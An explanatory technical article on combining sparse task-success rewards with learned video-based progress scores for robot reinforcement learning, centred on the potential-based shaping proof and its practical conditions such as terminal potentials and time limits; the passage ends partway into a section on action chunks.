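# Success signals and potential-based shaping for visual progress rewards

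## Task success, video-based progress scores and ways to combine them

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and changes its behaviour to collect more total reward. For a robot task, the simplest reward is a sparse success signal, which is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. Another option is a progress model, which estimates from images or video how far a task has advanced, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A progress score gives feedback at every moment, but a controller that maximises it may learn to look successful without finishing the task. One remedy is to keep the success signal and add the progress score in a limited role. Whether that works depends on whether the best behaviour under the combined reward is still the best behaviour for the task, whether learning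 gets faster or slower, and whether the success signal itself is correct.

### Opening a drawer

Suppose a robot arm has to open a drawer. At each time step, the arm and its surroundings are in some state (the joint angles, the position of the drawer, whether the fingers hold the handle), and the controller picks an action, perhaps a small movement of the gripper. A new state and a reward follow. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training consists of changing the policy. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, defines these terms formally in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Under the formal definition, a state must include everything about the past that affects the future. A camera image often doesn't contain all of this information. For example, when the gripper is in front of the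 handle, the image may not show whether the fingers have closed.

The policy's objective is the return, a discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99 and a sparse success signal, a drawer that opens on the 50th step is worth about 0.61 at the start of the attempt, and one that opens on the 100th step about 0.37. Discounting therefore favors opening the drawer sooner. Without it, both would be worth 1. Sutton and Barto give an exercise on this point, in which a robot earns +1 for escaping a maze, with no discounting, and never gets better at escaping.

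The value function gives the expected return from a state if the robot follows a given policy from there on. In the drawer task, the value is high when the fingers are hooked round the handle and low when the arm is folded in a corner. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state.

An attempt, or episode, ends when the arm reaches a terminal state, here the open drawer. No reward can follow a terminal state, so its value is zero by definition. A time limit can also end an episode. Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks, stops one of its tasks after 500 steps and records the episode as "truncated". If a time limit stopped the arm while its fingers were round the handle, the arm was probably about to succeed, and its state still had value. Software that treats the cut-off as a terminal state wrongly sets that value to zero.

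### Why success alone is hard to learn from

Sutton and Barto advise that the reward should specify what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take pieces and lose the game. By this standard, a sparse success signal is close to ideal.

Its practical weakness is that every attempt earns zero until the first success. An attempt in which the gripper closes on the handle and slips off earns no more than one in which the arm never approaches the drawer, so the learning algorithm has no basis for preferring one action to another. Suppose an untrained policy opens the drawer by luck once in 10,000 attempts, and an attempt takes 30 seconds. The average wait for the first success is then about 83 hours of robot time. The wait is worse for longer tasks, because several lucky events have to happen in a row. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan,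 Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls exploration under such rewards "prohibitively difficult" in long tasks that involve contact, and *RARM* (2026) cites the same weak supervision as its motivation for a denser reward.

The traditional answer is shaping, which gives small extra rewards for partial progress. A designer might reward the arm for bringing its gripper closer to the handle. This usually requires exact positions, which are often available only in a simulator, as Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewarding DINO*. Shaping is also easy to get wrong, as an experiment with a simulated bicycle showed in the 1990s.

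Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted a learning program to balance the bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded riding towards the goal and did not punish riding away from it. The bicycle went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point, earning on the way in and paying nothing on the way out. (Its tracks now decorate the cover of Sutton and Barto's book.)

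Klassen (2016) uses a numerical example to explain the flaw in the reward in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then give a total of −1 + 3 − 1 = 1. With no discounting, a bicycle that goes back and forth for long enough will earn more than the 100 points for reaching the goal. If each step back also loses 3 points, the same loop totals −2, as it did without the bonus.

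### How a model learns progress from video

A progress model replaces hand-written shaping and can be shared across many tasks. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods for evaluating robot behaviour, including progress models. Much of the training data is video of people successfully steering robots through tasks. Video of human hands adds variety and doesn't require a record of motor commands. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pretrained a model for real-robot use on EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection of first-person kitchen footage. Tan and colleagues used some 3,400 hours of robot, simulated and first-person human video, and *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used about 20,000 hours of robot demonstrations and human manipulation.

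Video does not come with progress marked on it, so the designers have to construct labels. The cheapest source is the clock. Nie and colleagues label a frame at time t in a successful demonstration with

y_t = (t − t₀) / (t_S − t₀),

where t₀ is the start of the relevant stretch and t_S the moment of completion. If a drawer takes ten seconds to open, the frame at four seconds gets the label 0.4, whatever it shows. Ayalew and colleagues apply the same idea to three frames from one video, a start, a goal and one in between, and label the middle frame by its relative position. Their network outputs a normal distribution over progress, and the reward is its mean minus a penalty for uncertainty.

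Clock labels treat elapsed time as a measure of progress. This is roughly accurate for a competent demonstration, but if the hand spends the first six of the ten seconds reaching for the handle, the label reaches 0.6 before the drawer has moved.

Ranking asks for less. The model sees two frames and has to give the higher score to the one that is further along. Krack and colleagues train with the loss

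ℓ = log(1 + exp(−yΔs/τ)),

where Δs is the first score minus the second, y is +1 if the first frame should win and −1 if the second should, and τ sets how sharply the loss responds. With τ = 2, as in their experiments, a gap of 4 in the right direction costs about 0.13 and the same gap in the wrong direction about 2.13. The correct order can come from the sequence of frames in a demonstration, as in the earlier method Rank2Reward. Krack and colleagues took it from hand-written rewards in simulated tasks, opening a drawer among them. Either way, ranking fixes the order of the scores and leaves their spacing loose: 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 satisfies the same comparisons as 0.1, 0.8, 0.9. That matters if the robot's reward is going to be a difference between scores.

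Some models therefore learn signed differences directly. Tan and colleagues' model takes a "before" frame and an "after" frame and outputs a "hop" between −1 and 1. Human annotators mark the key moments of each demonstration, and the researchers number the states sampled between these marks to give each one a progress value. A forward hop is the gain divided by the distance still to go, so a move from 0.4 to 0.7 is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. A backward hop is the loss divided by the distance already covered, so a fall from 0.7 to 0.35 is −0.5. When hops are chained, the running total always stays between 0 and 1. Errors still accumulate over a long attempt, so Tan and colleagues average the chained estimate with two others, one measured from the starting image and one from the goal image.

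### States that the videos never showed

Demonstrations show competent behaviour, but a policy at the start of training mostly does things they don't show, such as pushing the handle sideways, bumping the cabinet or closing its fingers on air. Ayalew and colleagues describe this early behaviour as "all-but-random" and warn that a reward learned only from expert videos does not reflect real progress there. Krack and colleagues go further and call such a reward undefined outside the demonstrated states. The network still outputs a number for every image, and some of those numbers will be too high. Tan and colleagues expect a policy to reach states with these inflated rewards as it explores. Training then reinforces the actions that led to them.

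Clock labels also fail to teach a model what a setback looks like, because smooth demonstrations contain none. Nie and colleagues give the example of a cup that slips from the gripper on its way to a shelf. The slip undoes some of the progress, but a model that has only seen progress rise with time may keep raising its score. *Yuheng* (2026) calls this an optimism bias on stalled or regressing attempts. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on videos of real robots and found the bias to be common. When elapsed time and the state of the task diverged, the scores of most progress models they examined tracked elapsed time. Signed comparison helps only partly, since a version of the model by Tan and colleagues detected fewer than half of the cases in which something already achieved was lost.

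There are several fixes, each with limitations. Some designers play demonstrations backwards to create examples of falling progress, but Liang and colleagues point out that reversed video does not show how a dropped object really falls. Krack and colleagues collected random as well as expert behaviour in their simulator, but their model still could not identify the exact frame in which an object slips from the gripper. Ayalew and colleagues keep updating the model during policy training and teach it to lower the scores of the policy's own frames to 0.9 of their current values, a step they call "push-back". This clearly helped on the harder tasks, but on a simple reaching task the return fell as training went on, perhaps because the model was by then lowering the scores of attempts that were as good as the expert's. Nie and colleagues annotated stalls, losses and recoveries in recordings of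 real robots, so that the model learns to give a lower score after a drop than before it. *Dream2Reward* (2026) uses no progress labels and instead compares each observed movement with the movement that a successful execution would have made.

### Three ways to use the score

However good the model, the designer still has to decide where its output goes. Write r for the success signal, s for the current state, s′ for the next one and Φ for the progress score. The reward at each step can then be any of these:

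| Use of the score | Reward at each step |
|---|---|
| In place of the task reward | Φ(s′) |
| As an auxiliary bonus with weight w | r + wΦ(s′) |
| As a potential | r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews shaping methods and likewise distinguishes adding a term to the reward from replacing the reward.

Training on the progress score alone is attractive because it needs no success signal, and it can work. Ayalew and colleagues trained policies on six simulated tasks using only their model's reward. On the drawer task, the policy overtook the comparison methods within a tenth of the training budget. Those methods also did not use the task reward, so the comparison does not show whether adding a success signal would have helped.

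For example, an arm might hold a drawer nine-tenths open, for a score of 0.9. Suppose this score replaces the success reward, γ is 0.99, and the episode ends when the drawer is fully open. Holding still forever is then worth 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90, while finishing at the next step is worth 1, so a policy that maximises this reward will hold still. If the episode instead continues after success, the arm can get more reward by holding the drawer fully open, at 1 per step. This works only if the model never gives a higher score to something that only resembles an open drawer.

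With an auxiliary bonus, the weight w determines whether hovering or finishing earns more reward. At w = 0.1, hovering earns 9 and finishing earns 1.1, so hovering is better even with the success signal. At w = 0.01, hovering earns 0.9 and finishing earns 1.01, so finishing is modestly better. Extra terms of this general kind are common in practice. Sutton and Barto suggest +1 for each object that a robot arm picks up and places, with a small penalty for jerky motion. CoRe, one of the methods in the survey by Liang and colleagues, adds a learned term to a reward written as code. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has relied on direct shaping terms that carry no guarantee about the final policy.

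Used as a potential, the score gives a positive reward only when it rises. Moving the drawer from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.094. Letting it slide back gives −0.105, and holding it at 0.9 gives −0.009 per step. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that adding a term of this form to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Tan and colleagues and Nie and colleagues both use their models this way, alongside a reward for completing the task.

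Only the bonus and the potential keep a separate success signal. Under replacement, if the model scores a closed drawer as open, training treats it as open, and no other signal can expose the error. A separate success signal can, if it is correct. A simulator can read the drawer's position exactly, but a physical robot often depends on a success detector, a rule or classifier that judges completion from sensor data and can also be wrong.

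## The proof that potential-based shaping keeps the optimal policy

Of the three ways to use a progress score, only using it as a potential comes with a proof that covers every environment. When the shaping term is F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a policy is optimal under r + F exactly when it is optimal under r. This holds for any task reward r, any potential Φ and any way that actions change the state. They also proved the converse, that no other kind of added term is guaranteed to keep the optimal policy in every environment. According to the online course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had the guarantee in 1975, and the 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell re-established it and added the converse.

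The proof assumes a discount factor below 1 and a potential that is bounded, fixed throughout training, a function of the state alone, and zero in terminal states. The potential does not have to be accurate. A progress score between 0 and 1 is bounded, but a model that works from camera images can violate the other conditions.

### How the shaping terms cancel

Suppose an attempt passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The return multiplies the shaping term at step t by γ^t, which gives

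γ^t[γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^{t+1}Φ(s_{t+1}) − γ^tΦ(s_t).

Each step therefore pays the change in a discounted potential, γ^tΦ(s_t), and this is why γ appears in the formula. Tan and colleagues reach the same expression from continuous time, by taking the increments of a potential that decays exponentially. Over three steps the sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

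The proof relies on the sum telescoping. The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, so the total after T steps is γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). With γ = 0.99 and a score of at most 1, γ^TΦ(s_T) is below 0.007 after 500 steps, and it vanishes as T grows. If the attempt ends in a terminal state, this term is zero because the potential there is zero. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀). *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed for a journey depends only on where it starts and ends.

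Under potential-based shaping, the bicycle would have earned no extra reward by riding in circles. A loop of n steps that returns to the same state s adds γ^nΦ(s) − Φ(s), which is zero or negative for any score Φ(s) between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and Φ(s) = 0.3, a loop of 100 steps adds about −0.19.

To get from returns to actions, let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping lowers the return of every path that starts in s by Φ(s), so it lowers the average over paths by the same amount, for every policy and hence for the best one:

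Q*_shaped(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s).

The Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the values available one step later, confirms this without any infinite sum. For the task reward it is

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max_{a′} Q*(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over possible next states. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_{a′}(Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

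This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. For γ below 1, the equation has only one solution, so Q* − Φ is the optimal Q-function of the shaped task.

The shift Φ(s) depends only on the state, so the best action stays the same. Suppose that in some state, pulling the drawer has a value of 0.90, adjusting the grip first has a value of 0.88, and the progress model outputs 0.5. The shaped values are then 0.40 and 0.38. If the model wrongly outputs 0.95, they are −0.05 and −0.07, and pulling is still better by 0.02. Multiplying all the model's scores by ten would not change the best action either, because ten times a potential is also a potential.

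Shaping also preserves the ranking of suboptimal policies, which is useful because training often stops short of the optimum. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if they differ by some combination of potential-based shaping, a positive scale factor, and changes that leave the expected reward of every action unchanged.

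The theorem preserves the optimal policies for whatever success signal r the designer supplies, even if r is wrong. Tan and colleagues, for instance, set r to 1 when their own model's progress estimate reaches 0.95, so an error in the model can change the optimal policy through r, though not through the shaping term F.

### What the converse rules out

The converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about how actions change the state. For any added term that does not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), there is some environment and task reward for which the term changes the set of optimal policies. Such a term may still leave that set unchanged in the robot's actual environment.

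Suppose the discounted total of an added term F is the same along every endless route from a given state s, and call that total −Φ(s). Splitting off the first step of a route gives −Φ(s) = F(s, s′) − γΦ(s′), which rearranges to F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). A term whose totals don't depend on the route is therefore potential-based. If F is not potential-based, two routes from the same state must have different totals, say 0.5 for route A and 0.2 for route B. Suppose the robot chooses between these routes, and the task reward is worth 0.2 on route B and nothing on route A. Route B is the right choice for the task, but adding F makes route A earn more, with 0.5 against 0.4 for route B.

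The 1999 version of the converse allows every conceivable transition, including a drawer that jumps from closed to open. A designer can usually rule out some transitions, and Jenner and colleagues showed that the converse still holds under some kinds of partial knowledge. It holds if, wherever two different next states are possible, the designer cannot rule out that different actions lead to them. In their example, a grid of cells, the designer knows that nothing can teleport but doesn't know where the walls are, and potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition.

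Full knowledge of the transitions does open up more options. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the exact condition for one known environment. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old one if and only if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R₂ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every action, with equality for the originally optimal actions and no others. Here Ψ plays the part of a new value function. The designer can choose it freely, as long as the optimal actions attain it and all other actions fall short. An auxiliary bonus with a small enough weight can pass this test. But running the test requires knowing which actions are optimal, and a designer who knew that would have little need for training.

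### Leaving out the discount

The obvious way to reward progress is to pay the plain gain, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). For a drawer that moves from 0.5 to 0.6 this is 0.1, against 0.094 with the discount, and the difference looks like a rounding matter. To see what it does, split the plain gain in two:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracket is potential-based shaping. The remainder is a payment at every step, in proportion to the score. Over a whole attempt the plain gains add up to

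Σ_{t≥0} γ^t[Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ_{t≥1} γ^{t−1}Φ(s_t).

With γ = 0.99, the extra reward at each step is at most 0.01. But the weights (1 − γ)γ^{t−1} sum to 1, so the extra term is a weighted average of all future scores and can be as large as 1, the same as the reward for success. Moving γ closer to 1 doesn't lower this maximum, because the extra reward at each step gets smaller but later rewards are discounted less.

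Tan and colleagues use this argument against making plain gains the whole reward. They conclude that the resulting policy will stay in a safe but unfinished state rather than take a risky path to completion. This conclusion depends on the risk, because the goal has the highest score and a policy that could reach it promptly and with certainty would still go there.

### A hand at the handle

For example, suppose a robot hand hovers at the drawer handle, where the progress score is 0.8. At each step, it can keep hovering or try to finish. An attempt succeeds with probability p, and success earns the success reward of 1 and ends the episode. If the attempt fails, the handle breaks, and the score drops to 0 and stays there. The discount factor is 0.99.

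Under the success reward alone, hovering forever earns 0 and trying earns p on average. Waiting doesn't improve the chance of success, so the optimal policy tries immediately, even if p is only 0.01.

If the score is added as an auxiliary bonus with weight w, hovering forever earns 0.8w/(1 − 0.99) = 80w. Completing the task with certainty earns 1 + w, if the model gives the open drawer a score of 1. Hovering is therefore better when w exceeds 1/79, or about 0.013. If a try succeeds only half the time, hovering is better at any weight above 0.0063.

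With undiscounted gains added to the success reward, hovering earns nothing, since the score doesn't change. A successful try earns 1 + (1 − 0.8) = 1.2 and a failed one earns −0.8, for an average of

1.2p − 0.8(1 − p) = 2p − 0.8.

Trying is therefore better than hovering only if p is above 0.4. A hand with a 30 percent chance of opening the drawer would hover forever, even though the task has no penalty for failing. Without the success reward, which is the case Tan and colleagues analyse, the average is p − 0.8, so p must exceed 0.8.

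With potential-based shaping, hovering earns 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.008 per step, for a discounted total of −0.8. The potential is zero at the end of a try, so a successful try earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and a failed one earns −0.8. If a try succeeds with probability p, its average return is p − 0.8, which is higher than the return from hovering for any p above 0.

| Reward | Hover forever | Try now | Trying is better if |
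|---|---|---|---|
| Success alone | 0 | p | p > 0 |
| Success plus w × score | 80w | p(1 + w) | p > 80w/(1 + w) |
| Success plus undiscounted gain | 0 | 2p − 0.8 | p > 0.4 |
| Success plus potential-based shaping | −0.8 | p − 0.8 | p > 0 |

The split in the previous section suggests that undiscounted gains should behave like a bonus with w = 0.01, but the table's threshold for that weight is about 0.79, not 0.4. The mismatch arises because finishing the episode cuts off all later bonuses, while an undiscounted gain gives the full rise to 1 on arrival, which is worth as much as collecting the bonus at the open drawer forever.

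### Shaping as a first guess

The table compares totals over an unlimited future. A learning program starts without these totals, and the early rewards can favor the option with the lower total. In the shaped version, a failed try immediately loses 0.8 of reward, while a step of hovering loses 0.008.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved a result that makes the effect on learning easier to follow. It concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action. After each step it moves the estimate by a fraction α of its error:

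Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[reward + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

One learner starts from some table Q₀ and receives the shaped reward, while another starts from Q₀ + Φ and receives only the task reward. Given the same experiences, both make the same changes to their tables, which can be proved by induction. If the changes have been the same so far, the second learner's estimates are higher by Φ(s) in state s and by Φ(s′) in state s′. The term Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so it comes out of the maximum, and the second learner's error contains an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). This equals the shaping reward in the first learner's error, so the next change is also the same.

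For example, let α be 0.5 and let a movement take the drawer from 0.5 to 0.6 without completing the task. The shaped learner raises its estimate from zero by half of 0.094, to 0.047. The other learner's estimate goes from 0.5 to 0.547. The two estimates still differ by 0.5, as they do for every action in that state. Most exploration rules, including the common ones that usually pick the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one, depend only on the differences between actions' estimates. Under such a rule, both learners choose their next actions with the same probabilities.

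So potential-based shaping amounts to an initial guess about the value of each state, which experience then overwrites. A bad guess leaves the optimal policy unchanged but can make learning much slower. Suppose the hand is at the handle, trying succeeds with probability 0.3, and the learner has already estimated the value of trying as 0.3. Without shaping, its estimate for hovering starts at 0, so trying looks better. With the potential, the estimate for hovering starts at 0.8. Each update with α = 0.1 multiplies that estimate by 0.999, so a learner that always picks the action with the higher estimate hovers for about 980 steps before it tries again.

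A guess that is too low can make the goal slow to find. Wiewiora points out that a learner has to reach the goal before it can find an optimal policy. Earlier work had shown that if the initial values lie below the true ones, this search can take time exponential in the number of states and actions. With optimistic initial values and no randomness in the environment, it takes only polynomial time. The choice of potential can therefore greatly affect how long learning takes, even though the 1999 theorem holds for every potential.

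Wiewiora extends the equivalence to Sarsa and similar learning algorithms, and recommends that people who store values in a table initialize it with the potential instead of shaping the reward. A robot that works from images estimates values with a neural network, not a table, and an update for one image also changes the estimates for others. Wiewiora left the continuous case for future work, so for robots the equivalence is only a rough guide to what shaping does.

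### The ideal potential and the cost of finding it

If shaping is a first guess, the best guess should be V*(s), the value of the state under an optimal policy. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, show what this does to the reward. With Φ = V*, the expected shaped reward for an action is

E[r + γV*(s′) − V*(s)] = Q*(s, a) − max_{a′} Q*(s, a′).

An action's average reward is zero if the action is optimal and negative otherwise. The learner can therefore tell from this average whether an action was a mistake, and no longer has to work out which of many earlier actions led to a success.

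The rule holds only on average. Suppose a try at the handle succeeds half the time, so V* there is 0.5. A try then earns +0.5 or −0.5, which averages to 0, while a step of hovering earns −0.005. Trying is the optimal action and has the better average, but half the time it loses far more than hovering does. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that single samples can break the rule, and they rely on averaging over batches of data.

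Using V* as the potential is also circular, since anyone who knew V* would have nearly solved the task. Zou and colleagues avoid this by learning an approximate V* from a family of related tasks and using it as the potential for new ones. A visual progress model is another attempt at a substitute for V*, though it estimates a different quantity. If a competent robot opens a drawer in 100 steps and γ = 0.99, V* is 0.37 at the start, 0.61 with 50 steps to go and 1 just before the last step. A progress model trained on clock labels should output about 0, 0.5 and 0.99 at those points. These outputs are in the right order and roughly match V* near the end, but they can be far off when the robot has a weak grip. The image may then show 80 percent progress when the chance of success may be 10 percent.

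The 1999 theorem doesn't estimate how much time a good guess could save. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound, but for a different use of the guess. It starts from UCBVI, an algorithm for small environments with a fixed number of steps H per attempt and no discounting. UCBVI plans with a model built from its own experience and gives each action an exploration bonus. The bonus shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of times the algorithm has taken that action in that state, so rarely tried actions look attractive and the algorithm eventually explores everything.

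The modified algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, receives an approximate value function Ṽ that may be too low by at most a factor of β, so V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state. It scales the exploration bonus by Ṽ and caps its value estimate for each state at βṼ(s). Suppose the best action in some state is worth 0.9, and a second action leads to a region where the cap is 0.5. After enough visits, the algorithm stops taking the second action and no longer explores states that can be reached only through such actions.

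Gupta and colleagues measure the cost of learning by regret, the total shortfall from the optimal policy over T attempts. In simplified form, their bound has one term that grows with log T and another that grows with √T. The √T term depends only on the states that Ṽ could not rule out. Its leading part is proportional to

Hβ · max Ṽ · √(remaining states × actions × T),

up to logarithmic factors, where the standard analysis they compare with has H² in front. The number of states enters through a square root, so ruling out half of them lowers this part by about 29 percent. Larger savings need a guess that rules out nearly everything, or one that greatly reduces the factor H.

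Gupta and colleagues' results in simulated mazes are consistent with this. The guess gave a large gain over plain UCBVI in a corridor with the start in the middle and the goal at one end, because the algorithm could ignore the wrong half. The gain was much smaller when the start was at one end, where there was little to rule out. Capping the values generally helped more than scaling the bonuses. They made their guesses by multiplying the true V* by random factors, a much milder kind of error than a vision model's.

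The bound does not apply when γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the reward, because a potential acts as an initial value estimate that learning changes, while UCBVI-Shaped applies its cap throughout. Progress scores also fit the assumption badly. A clock-labelled model is trained to output 0 at the start of a task, but the starting state has a positive value, which no multiple of 0 can reach. With this Ṽ, the algorithm would cap the starting state's value at zero.

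### When no attempt succeeds

If the success signal never fires, r is always zero and every policy's return under the shaped reward is −Φ(s₀). An arm that pulls the drawer to 0.99 and stops there gets the same return as an arm that stays folded in the corner. This follows from the theorem, because all unsuccessful policies have a return of zero under the success reward alone, and shaping preserves the ordering of policies, including ties.

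Before the first success, shaping can therefore guide the learner only while its value estimates are still wrong. In Wiewiora's version, the estimates start at Φ, so they favor actions that lead to high scores, but they decay without any reward. If the learner fully updates every state and action in each sweep, the highest estimate shrinks by at least 1 percent per sweep. It is at most half its original size after 69 sweeps and at most a hundredth after 459.

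Something similar happens in methods that train a neural network, often called a critic, to estimate the value of states. Such a method may judge a stretch of 50 steps by the rewards received plus the critic's estimate V̂ for the state at the end. With no success, this comes to

γ^50[Φ(s₅₀) + V̂(s₅₀)] − Φ(s₀).

An untrained critic outputs values near zero, so a stretch ending at a score of 0.8 looks about 0.36 better than one ending at 0.2. As the critic learns, V̂ approaches −Φ, the bracketed term goes to zero, and the two stretches look equally good. The policy has to reach its first success before then, or later by chance.

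## Where learned visual potentials meet or break the proof's conditions

The proof works because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. With a learned progress model, the proof applies only if the software adds a score when the robot arrives in a situation and subtracts the same score when it leaves, with no score remaining in the total when the attempt ends. Camera images, frame-by-frame comparisons, retraining and routine engineering choices can all interfere with this, though a small code change usually fixes the problem.

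### How an attempt ends

After T steps, the shaping terms add up to γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term vanishes in an endless attempt, but robot attempts are short, and the robot's actions help determine the final state. As *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out, that term therefore depends on the policy and can change which policy is best. In 2017, Grześ proposed the standard remedy of setting the potential to zero in every terminal state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the intuition that no later step subtracts the score added by the last transition.

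A progress model's output will not satisfy this rule by itself, because it should be about 1 for a picture of an open drawer. The software has to replace that output with zero when the episode ends. Bahrpeyma stresses that designers must impose this condition explicitly on any learned potential.

Forgetting the rule is harmless if success is the only way for an attempt to end, because a leftover score of 1 at every success has the same effect as doubling the success reward. If attempts can end in other ways, a policy that fails can score higher than one that succeeds. Suppose an attempt also ends when the handle breaks, and the software keeps the model's last score. A policy that yanks the drawer nine-tenths open and breaks the handle on the 20th step gets a leftover of 0.99^20 × 0.9, or 0.736. A careful policy that opens the drawer on the 100th step gets 0.99^100 × 2, or 0.732, from the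 success reward and the leftover combined.

Time limits can cause the same error. For the hand at the drawer handle, trying is the right choice at any success probability p above 0. But if the software treats a 100-step limit as a true end and leaves the score at 0.8, hovering until the limit leaves 0.99^100 × 0.8, about 0.29, in the total. Trying then gives a higher total only if p is above 0.29. This threshold rises as the limit approaches, reaching 0.72 with ten steps to go.

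The size of this error depends on both the step limit and the discount factor. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses a limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99 in a navigation study, so at most about 4 percent of a final score would remain. One of the simulated task collections used by Nie and colleagues has a limit of 280 steps and γ = 0.998, so 57 percent would remain if the software kept the score.

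The right treatment depends on what the limit means. If the task has a real deadline, the state at the deadline is terminal and its potential must be zero. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* extends this to episodes of varying length by setting the potential to zero at whatever time the episode ends. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the software should keep the score and also keep the critic's estimate of what would have followed. An accurate critic for the shaped reward outputs V − Φ, where V is the value under the success reward, so the two contributions add up to

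γ^T[Φ(s_T) + V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)] = γ^TV(s_T),

and the score disappears. Mixing the two treatments produces an error in one direction or the other:

| Final score | Critic's estimate at the limit | Error in the return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | None | Correct if the limit is only a convenience |
| Set to zero | Set to zero | None | Correct if the deadline is real |
| Kept | Set to zero | +γ^TΦ(s_T) | Rewards running out of time at a high score |
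| Set to zero | Kept | −γ^TΦ(s_T) | Penalises running out of time at a high score |

In their simulated experiments, Nie and colleagues set both to zero at true endings and at time limits. This is consistent, but it makes the deadline part of the task. An arm that reaches the limit with a score of 0.8 gets a reward of −0.8 on its last step, whatever it did on that step. The policy and critic cannot anticipate this loss unless they receive the remaining time as an input.

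Setting the potential to zero in terminal states also affects the step rewards a learner receives long before it can estimate episode totals. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use potentials that run from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, in a maze where stepping into lava ends the episode. With zero potential in terminal states, a step into lava from halfway along the route gives about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about +0.12. The shaping total for the whole episode is the same either way, so lava is never the optimal choice, but an untrained policy may still be drawn to it.

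Scores between 0 and 1 have the opposite effect, since every ending subtracts the score the robot has built up. If the model outputs 0.99 just before the drawer is fully open, the finishing step earns a reward of only 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, hardly more than an ordinary step. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) avoids this by capping its potential at 0.9, so that finishing always earns at least 0.1. The policy-invariance theorem doesn't require the cap, but the cap makes the success reward easier to learn from.

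For the same reason, adding a constant to the score is not neutral in a task that ends. The constant can't be added to terminal states, so it lowers the total of every attempt that reaches one by the same amount. An endless attempt loses that amount too, but much more gradually. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that adding c to their potential takes c off the last step of a completed episode and only 0.01c off each earlier step.

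Some researchers break the zero rule on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves non-zero potentials in terminal states, giving up the guarantee of an identical optimal policy for a stronger effect on learning speed. This may help when success is rare, because every failed attempt has the same shaped return under the zero rule, whereas non-zero terminal potentials still rank failures by how far they got. The drawback is that below the threshold calculated above, a risky attempt is no longer worthwhile.

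### Policies that choose several actions at once

Many robot policies choose a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk, and carry it out before choosing again. Nie and colleagues use chunks of five steps in simulation and 25 steps for some tasks on physical robots. For a chunk of k steps, the correct shaping term is

γ^kΦ(s_{t+k}) − Φ(s_t).

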